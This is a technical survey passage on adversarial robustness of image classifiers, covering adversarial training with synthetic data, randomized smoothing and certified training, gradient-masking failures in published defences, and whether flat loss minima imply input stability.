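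Synthetic images mostly come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures step by step. The following RobustBench entries all use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, so differences between them come mainly from the data and training recipe.

| Additional training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
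| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 20 million synthetic, from a better diffusion model | 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

*CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255.*

Image quality mattered more than quantity, and better images also raised clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while training a vision transformer, an architecture that usually needs a lot of data. With real images alone, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy from adversarial training is therefore due to too little data, at least for this architecture.

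### The price in computation and clean accuracy

Each step of adversarial training has to run an attack first. With the usual ten PGD steps, an iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Larger networks and datasets increase the computation further. Their best network leads the table for CIFAR-10, where the task is to sort tiny images into ten classes. Training it took 300 million different synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

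To find out how far more computation could go, the group trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on datasets of different sizes and qualities. They fitted the loss under attack with formulas that, for perfect synthetic images, reduce to

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the cost of their best network. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is fragile, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. Within the range they tested, the formulas were useful. They indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget,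 and a network with less than a third as many weights then beat it by about one point.

Part of the predicted ceiling comes from the benchmark. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, and on average labelled about 64% of them correctly. If people also got every other image right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like another class. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small and the judges knew its purpose, but it undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label.

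Bunzel measured how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, using all 186 adversarially trained networks on four RobustBench tables. The second column below includes only the networks for which someone has published the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

| Setting | Average clean accuracy lost, same architecture | Clean accuracy, ten most robust networks | Best ordinary classifier |
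|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.9 points | 93.65% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 93.80% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.0 points | 74.87% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 77.94% | 91.00% |

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary classifiers overstates the accuracy lost by making a network robust, because those classifiers often have stronger architectures. The average gap between robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture includes many older methods, so it overstates the loss from the newest ones. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks published in 2020 averaged 84.56% clean accuracy, and those published in 2023 averaged 93.16%. The loss on CIFAR-100 remains large. That dataset has only 500 training images for each of its 100 classes, so the network has less data for learning robust patterns in each class.

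Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, an ensemble of this kind, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it has to run both networks on every image.

### Changes that training did not include

Adversarial training guarantees, at most, a low loss on the training images under one kind of attack. Mądry and colleagues' networks were at least as accurate at radii smaller than the one used in training. The accuracy of their MNIST network, trained at a radius of 0.3, fell sharply just beyond it.

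Protection in one norm also carries over poorly to another. A CIFAR-10 network that withstood every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 would be guaranteed safe only up to an ℓ2 length of 0.031, about a sixteenth of the standard ℓ2 radius, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one colour value. In practice networks do better than this worst case, and scale helps. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports training a network with a billion weights on a billion images against ℓ∞ attacks. The network also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points against ℓ2 attacks and 13 points against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total size of all the changes.

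### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training does not establish whether a better attack exists. Randomized smoothing settles this for individual images with a proof. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter established its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Start with any classifier f, and add Gaussian noise η to the image, which shifts each input value independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often over many random draws of x + η. Let pA be the probability of that class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to x with an ℓ2 length below

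R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer of g. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide. The probability of class A falls fastest if the boundary of f is a flat surface at right angles to δ. Even then, it falls only to

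Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. By the same argument, the runner-up's probability rises at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two meet when ‖δ‖ equals R, and until then class A stays ahead.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If an attacker makes a change of length 0.5, class A still has a probability of at least 0.61. The proof holds for any architecture and weights of f, which matter only because they determine how reliably f recognises noisy images.

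Achieving this reliability lowers clean accuracy because the network must recognise objects through heavy noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of 27.7, about 43 times the certified radius R. Less noise makes the images easier to classify but reduces R for the same probabilities.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. Even if f gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9. Certifying one image this way takes 100,000 runs of the network, far more than an ordinary prediction needs.

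The certificate is for the ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ∞ radius that a given ℓ2 radius guarantees shrinks as the number of input values grows. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers every ℓ∞ change up to about 3/255. Covering 8/255 would need a radius of 1.74, which with σ = 0.5 requires pA to be about 99.97%. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that radius covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.33/255, while the benchmark allows 4/255.

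Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated one. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. A certificate proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same within radius R of the image. The answer may still be wrong, and it may change beyond R.

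### Noise, filters and purification

Noise can also be added to adversarial training, though without certifying robustness. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to each image and then smooths it with a filter that preserves sharp edges, both in training and in use. The largest network reached 90.12% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.32% under AutoAttack. An attack that averages gradients over many noise samples reduced robust accuracy to 73.00%. A network of the same architecture without the noise and filter has 93.04% clean and 71.41% robust accuracy, though it trained on three times as many synthetic images.

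Without adversarial training, the noise and filter were much weaker defences. A small network that used them kept 36.5% accuracy under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack but only 18.9% when the attack averaged over the noise. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter hides gradients at radii beyond those used in training, because it helped less there against an attack they designed to get around it.

Purification extends the filtering idea by using a generative model to restore the image. In the diffusion version, the defender adds enough noise to mask the attacker's perturbation, runs a diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. The method tries to undo the attacker's move away from the data by restoring a natural-looking image. It can protect an existing classifier without retraining it, and it isn't designed for just one perturbation norm. But it has to run a large model,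 often many times, for each image, and too much noise erases the object as well as the attack. It also offers no guarantee by itself, and its apparent robustness can shrink when an attacker targets the purifier and classifier as one system.

Purification and smoothing work well together because a purifier makes noisy images easier to recognise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues placed an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier, without retraining either, and applied the smoothing certificate to the pair. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, up from 49% in 2019.

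### Training with provable bounds

Certified training gives a guarantee without random noise. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each input could take under attack, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If a unit adds up its inputs with weights wᵢ, and each input can vary by up to rᵢ in either direction, the sum can vary by up to |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ in either direction. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact worst-case drop in the score, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The image is provably safe if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

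In deeper networks the ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two units copy the input x, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the method treats the copies as independent and allows any value from −2ε to 2ε. These errors grow from layer to layer, so the bounds rarely prove anything about an ordinary network. Certified training therefore minimises the loss computed from these worst-case scores, which pushes the weights towards values that give tight bounds.

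The proof covers every ℓ∞ change up to ε, but it severely restricts the weights. RobustBench includes one such network, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). It has 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% provable robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is at most 0.4 points above the proven figure. Empirical defences provide no such guarantee, but the adversarially trained network that leads RobustBench classifies more than twice as many images correctly, both clean and under attack.

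### Current scores

RobustBench's tables are no longer complete, because their newest networks date from 2024. The table below lists their leading networks alongside results published elsewhere, some of which are higher.

| Setting | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
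| | Stalder and colleagues | 90.12% | 73.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | RobustBench leader | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| | *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* | – | 71.0% |

*Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, except for the CIFAR-100 leader (the lowest figure from any known attack) and Stalder and colleagues (AutoAttack averaged over the noise).*

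The networks Bunzel lists as RobustBench leaders for ℓ2 and ImageNet may be less robust than their scores suggest. Both use MeanSparse, a step added after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. A stronger attack lowered a MeanSparse network's score from 75.28% to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100.

Wu and colleagues' results come from vision transformers trained with TRADES on synthetic images. Their smaller transformer has a third as many weights as the convolutional network that previously held the record. After the same number of passes through the data, it scored 71.31% and the convolutional network scored 70.69%. The larger transformer needed five times as many passes to reach 74.97%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a smaller addition to adversarial training and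 reports a gain of 4.99 points against a combination of attacks for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

A method that acts on the weights should be compared with networks of similar size and training data. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without additional images reaches 52.48% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18 and 58.04% with the larger WideResNet-34-10, both at about 85% clean accuracy. A weight-space method that keeps an ordinary network's clean accuracy near 95% would have an advantage even if its robust accuracy were somewhat lower, provided that its robustness holds up under equally strong attacks.

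## How can one tell whether a defence removed a weakness or only moved it?

A defence has moved a weakness if the old adversarial examples fail on the changed network but new ones of the same size succeed. To check, a tester has to compute a new attack on the changed network, but that attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Since 2016, researchers have re-tested more than twenty published defences with better attacks, and nearly all the defences proved much weaker than first reported.

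### Moved and hidden weaknesses

If each of the earlier linear classifier's 3,072 weights has an absolute value of 0.01, an attacker at ε = 8/255 can lower an image's score of 0.5 by 0.96. A defence could reverse the sign of half the weights and adjust the constant b so that the image still scores 0.5. The old adversarial change would then lower the score by 0.48 through the untouched weights and raise it by 0.48 through the reversed ones, so it would have no effect. An attack computed on the new weights would lower the score by 0.96 again. The classifier would look robust if it were tested only with the old change, but the image would be exactly as vulnerable as before.

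A different change to the weights hides the weakness without moving it. Multiplying all the original weights and b by 100 leaves every prediction and every adversarial example the same. But the image's score becomes 50, and the probability of the correct class, 1/(1 + e⁻⁵⁰), falls short of 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²². A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds this probability to exactly 1. The computed loss and input gradient are therefore zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction to follow.

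*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that deprive an attacker of a useful gradient. It also showed that transfer attacks can get around such defences. In one test, a defended network misclassified up to 71.25% of the adversarial examples computed on a surrogate model.

Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinarily trained networks that classify images from paper ballots. The networks' outputs had reached maximum confidence, so the gradients were too small for the computer's number format to represent.

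### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of hidden gradients is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but divide its class scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities.
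2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image, such as 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its scores by T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

On one of the networks tested, distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. It also made the gradients that the attack relied on 10³⁰ times smaller.

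Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attributed the attack's low success rate to the size of the scores. During training, the second network learns to produce scores T times as large to make up for the division by T, but the scores are no longer divided when the network is in use. With T = 100, the absolute scores for an image added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The probabilities therefore round to 0 or 1, as they do in the linear classifier with weights multiplied by 100. After Carlini and Wagner accounted for the large scores and made two smaller changes to the attack, its success rate on handwritten digits rose from 0.45% to 96.4%. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network.

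*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced attacks for three measures of the size of a change, and all three succeeded on every image tested. These attacks look for the smallest change that works, with no limit on its size, so the distances are more informative than the success rate. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance to the easiest wrong class was 0.17 without distillation and 0.36 with it. Distillation may have helped a little, but the average distance was still inside the standard radius of 0.5. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had almost no correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example, although raising it from 1 to 100 had cut an older attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%.

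Carlini and Wagner also computed adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one. Examples that fooled the first network with enough confidence fooled the second almost every time. Distillation had therefore left weak points in place and hidden them from the usual attacks. The method's inventors accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it.

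### Re-evaluations in 2018 and 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that had been presented, without proof, as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for masking that results from a defence's design. Some of these contained a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others behaved randomly, so a gradient calculated on one run was a poor guide to the next. The rest passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks designed to handle these obstacles defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their accuracy below what had been claimed.

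Researchers who proposed later defences responded by testing them against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. By 2020 nearly all of them did so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, using only known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack built for some other defence. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

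| Defence | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ADP) | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |

*Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.031 is about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated the first three entries, and Tramèr and colleagues the last two.*

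Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for a brighter value. It was meant to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for fragility. When combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy. The attack used during training was too weak, so the network never learned to withstand a stronger one.

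The error-correcting defence combines several networks, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question about the class. Its original evaluation reported nearly 40% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and its authors read the decline in accuracy as the radius grew as evidence against gradient masking. But at that radius an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives all those grey images one label, so it can classify at most 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The reported 40% therefore showed that the attack was failing, and Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to unstable arithmetic in the code.

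### Ensemble diversity

Adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP, tries to stop adversarial examples from transferring between the members of an ensemble. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three small networks together and averaged their probabilities. For each training image, they took each network's nine probabilities for the wrong classes and scaled them into a vector of length 1. The diversity D is the squared volume spanned by the three vectors. It is 1 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they lie in one plane. Training minimises the usual loss minus

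α · H + β · ln D,

where H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. The main experiments used α = 2 and β = 0.5.

The networks can still agree on the correct class, so clean accuracy did not fall (93.4%, against 93.2% for an ensemble without the extra terms). An attack that pushes one network towards "frog" should push another towards a different wrong class, leaving the correct class ahead on average. Adversarial examples did transfer less between the networks, and accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.01 rose from 23.4% to 48.4%.

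That attack had stopped too early. Each step was ε/10 long, so ten steps could move an input value by at most ε, but a random start can leave the value almost 2ε from the far edge of the permitted range. The published results contained a hint of this, because the same attack without the random start reduced accuracy further, to 46.6%.

When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the attack's step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, beyond which more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and works back towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats.

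ADP made adversarial examples harder to find with a ten-step attack, but it did not remove them. Low transfer between ensemble members gives little protection, because a white-box attacker can compute one change against the average of all three. This matters for the weight-space methods because Raghavan and Thomson used ADP as a comparison for their own ensemble.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

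*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a more recent defence that gives a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. It takes predictions from many of the network's layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer. The paper reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. These results were close to or above the best at the time. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which is common in robust networks.

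Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained a version with the released code. They first checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples that were certain to exist. To do this, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image had a misclassified neighbour within the radius. The attack passed this check only 60% of the time. They then built stronger attacks, with the following results in the corrected version of their report:

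| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Strongest combination | 10.9% | 13.6% |

*Accuracy on 100 test images at ℓ∞ 8/255, averaged over ten runs.*

Adversarial examples computed without CrossMax fooled the full defence more often than examples computed with it, so CrossMax was masking the gradient. The remaining accuracies of 11% and 14% are above the zero expected of an undefended network but far below the original figures. With 100 images, each percentage could easily be several points off, but the drops of 34 and 51 points are much larger than that.

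The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that its perturbations were too large. Each round of the attack started from the previous round's output and could add another 8/255. After 20 rounds the total could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any image grey. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues corrected the error and now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

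Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses 54 layers. Even if that figure holds, it is about half the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained network.

Fort also objects to the radius. At a lecture, the audience mostly agreed with the network's wrong answers on two attacked images, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. The images were selected and the audience had a short list of possible answers, so the result cannot show how often this happens, but it supports Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that a change of 8/255 sometimes hides the original object. Changes that people can recognise are still poor evidence of robustness, because this defence produced them while failing on almost nine images in ten.

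### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, a step used in the models with RobustBench's top ℓ2 and ImageNet scores, is a smaller case. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) applied it to adversarially trained networks without changing their weights. Before each activation function, the step replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. Small variations around the average should carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.67% to 44.78%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.05 points.

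MeanSparse replaces a range of values with a constant, which also makes the gradient zero throughout that range. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this gradient masking but argue that the improvement is real because it persisted under attacks that do not use gradients and under an adaptive attack of their own. However, a stronger attack that substitutes a usable gradient for the missing one lowers the network's accuracy under attack to 42.25% on RobustBench. The lowest known figure for the same network without MeanSparse is 42.66%, so the entire gain disappears. The roughly 42% accuracy that remains comes from adversarial training.

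### Three tests for a changed network

Most of these failures came from components that a defence added, such as random noise or rounding. A method that only changes the weights adds no such components, but the resulting network can still produce saturated outputs. The method's authors can also still stop an attack too early or reuse adversarial examples made for the original network. Three tests help to detect these problems.

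One can recompute the attack on the changed network, using the same norm and radius, and compare the new adversarial examples with those computed on the original network.

| Old examples | Fresh examples | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Succeed | The weakness has moved |
| Succeed | Succeed | The weakness is still in place |
| Succeed | Fail | The fresh attack is faulty, probably because of gradient masking |
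| Fail | Fail | The weakness is gone, as far as this attack can tell |

Most networks fall between these cases. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network, for instance, withstood most adversarial examples computed on an ordinary copy but fewer than half of those computed on the hardened network itself.

The fresh attack has to run until more steps and starting points no longer lower accuracy, and at least one attack should work without gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows that a defence can pass such a test. It compares image-compression models used to purify attacked images. One model did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed when the attacker used substitute gradients. Another, built to produce realistic images, lost little accuracy under the adaptive attacks. Attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or nearly the strongest, as expected when nothing masks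 the gradients. But at a perturbation radius of 16/255, substitute gradients sometimes worked better, so some masking may appear at larger radii.

One way to check a defence's evaluation is to enlarge the attack radius until accuracy must fall. If input values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. At a radius of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy must be zero for any classifier that uses more than one label. If accuracy levels off above these limits, or rises with the radius, the attack is faulty. One of the ballot networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* showed this kind of erratic behaviour as the radius increased.

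Passing this test proves little, because attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere worked well at large radii but missed most adversarial examples at 8/255. Results at intermediate radii are also worth reporting, because a defence may push the weak points just beyond the tested radius, as adversarial training did for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network.

One way to tell is to test the defence against other kinds of perturbation, because a network that resists ℓ∞ changes may still misclassify images after ℓ2 changes, rotations or altered colours. *Auto-ART* summarises a benchmark that tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Worst-case accuracy over these attacks was below random guessing, even for defences that improved average accuracy.

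When a defended network scores low on a new kind of attack, the original network must be tested on the same attack, since it may have been just as vulnerable. If the defended network does worse than the original, the defence has exchanged one weakness for another. If both do equally badly, the defence has not addressed that kind of perturbation.

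## Does a flat loss around the weights imply stability around the input?

A flat loss can protect a network against attacks only if every small change to an image has the same effect as some small change to the weights. This is true of a single linear layer, but in a deep network a tiny change to the image can have the same effect as a very large change to the later weights. Simply making the network more confident can also flatten the loss, but this leaves every adversarial example in place.

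### Exchanging an input change for a weight change

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the output changes by Wδ. A change to the weights can produce exactly the same output:

W(x + δ) = (W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²)x.

The identity holds because xᵀx = ‖x‖². The change to the weights is at most ‖δ‖/‖x‖ times the size of W. For an image with every value at 0.5 and an attack at 8/255, this ratio is about 6%, as in the earlier linear example.

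The first layer of a deep network also multiplies the raw image. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this fact to connect the gradient for the weights with the gradient for the input. Let g be the rate at which the network's output f changes with the first layer's result, W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is gxᵀ, and the input gradient is W₁ᵀg. It follows that

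‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∂f/∂W₁‖.

If the output responds weakly to the first-layer weights W₁, it also responds weakly to the image, as long as W₁ is not too large and the image is not too dark. For a network that fits its training data exactly under a squared-error loss, the total curvature of the loss equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. At a flat minimum, the gradient of the output with respect to the image is therefore small, on average, at the training images.

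Ma and Ying tested this on a fully connected network trained on the clothing-image dataset FashionMNIST and a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each network many times with different learning rates and batch sizes. The average weight and input gradients rose and fell together across the trained networks, and both were smallest after training with large learning rates and small batches.

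This links flatness to stability, but a small input gradient at an image limits only the effect of very small changes to that image. A ReLU network, whose hidden units output max(0, z), can become much steeper a short distance away. Ma and Ying extend their bound to a neighbourhood of each training image by assuming that the weight gradients do not grow much when the weights change slightly. The bound also limits only an average, so a few images may have large input gradients. It applies to squared error, whereas most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, whose curvature can vanish even when the scores change sharply with the input.

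In later layers, the exchange works only for a change to that layer's own input, which can be far larger than the change to the image. Suppose a network with a single input has the score

s = 1 − 5 · max(0, 100x − 51),

and a training example has x = 0.5. The hidden unit is off, so raising its outgoing weight from 5 to 50 has no effect, and the loss is perfectly flat with respect to that weight. Raising x by only 0.02 turns the unit on and lowers the score from 1 to −4.

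One can limit such jumps by assuming that the layers before the last are Lipschitz with constant C, so a change of length ε in the image moves their output by at most Cε. If C is 20, their output has length 10 and ε is 0.5, the matching change to the last layer's weights can be as large as the weights themselves. Flatness in a small neighbourhood of the weights does not protect against a change that large.

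### Measuring sharpness

At a minimum the loss has no slope, so a small change u to the weights raises it by about ½uᵀHu. The matrix H is the Hessian, which contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, examine four common measures:

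- The spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the sharpest direction.
- The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. It determines how much the loss rises on average when all the weights change at random.
- ε-sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a ball of fixed radius around the weights, divided by one plus the loss at the centre.
- Volume flatness is the size of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within a fixed amount of its value there.

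The spectral norm and the trace describe the loss surface only at the minimum. In the network with the inactive unit, that unit would affect neither measure, however strongly it reacts once it turns on.

### Rescaling one layer against the next

Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number α and all the weights out of it by 1/α leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, because max(0, αz) equals α · max(0, z). *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) states the rule for whole layers, where each layer's weights can be multiplied by a different positive factor as long as the factors multiply to one.

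Because of this freedom, measures of sharpness can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, let f(x) = v · max(0, ux) be a network with two weights, with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². Every pair of positive weights with uv = 1 fits the example and computes the same function, whose slope is 1 for positive inputs. But the trace of the Hessian is u² + v², which is 2 when both weights are 1 and 100.01 when u = 10 and v = 0.1.

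Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be made arbitrarily sharp. Rescaling the weights leaves the network's function unchanged but can make the spectral norm of the Hessian as large as one likes. Measured by volume, every minimum is instead infinitely flat, because the loss stays constant along the endless path of rescaled weights. The same argument applies to deeper networks.

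Networks that compute the same function have the same adversarial examples, whatever their trace or spectral norm, so a high value of either is not evidence of fragility. A low value could still be evidence of robustness. In the two-weight network, u² + v² is at least 2uv, so the trace is at least twice the slope of the function. Ma and Ying argue similarly that although Dinh and colleagues showed flatness is not necessary for accuracy on new data, it may still be sufficient.

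Some newer measures remove the effect of rescaling. The simplest correction multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. In the two-weight network, the curvature with respect to u is v², so the corrected value is u²v², which is 1 for every equivalent pair. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2021) bases its single-layer measure on this idea. *Rényi Sharpness* instead uses an entropy, and notes that measures unaffected by the same rescaling can still differ in how well they correlate with accuracy on new data.

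In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) standardise the weights before measuring flatness. They divide each hidden unit's incoming weights by their length and multiply its outgoing weights by that length. They also scale the last layer to a fixed size, since multiplying all the class scores by a positive number doesn't change which is highest. They measure flatness by how the share of misclassified training images, rather than the loss, responds to changes in the weights. Networks that were flatter by this measure did better on new images. The study did not test the networks against adversarial attacks.

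### Relative sharpness

Walter and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR in 2026, adapted relative flatness to adversarial robustness. They split the network into a feature extractor φ, which contains every layer but the last, and a last layer with weight matrix w, whose scores the softmax function converts into class probabilities ŷ. Relative sharpness is the squared size of w multiplied by the trace of the Hessian for w. For one image and the cross-entropy loss, it has a simple formula:

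κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · ‖φ(x)‖².

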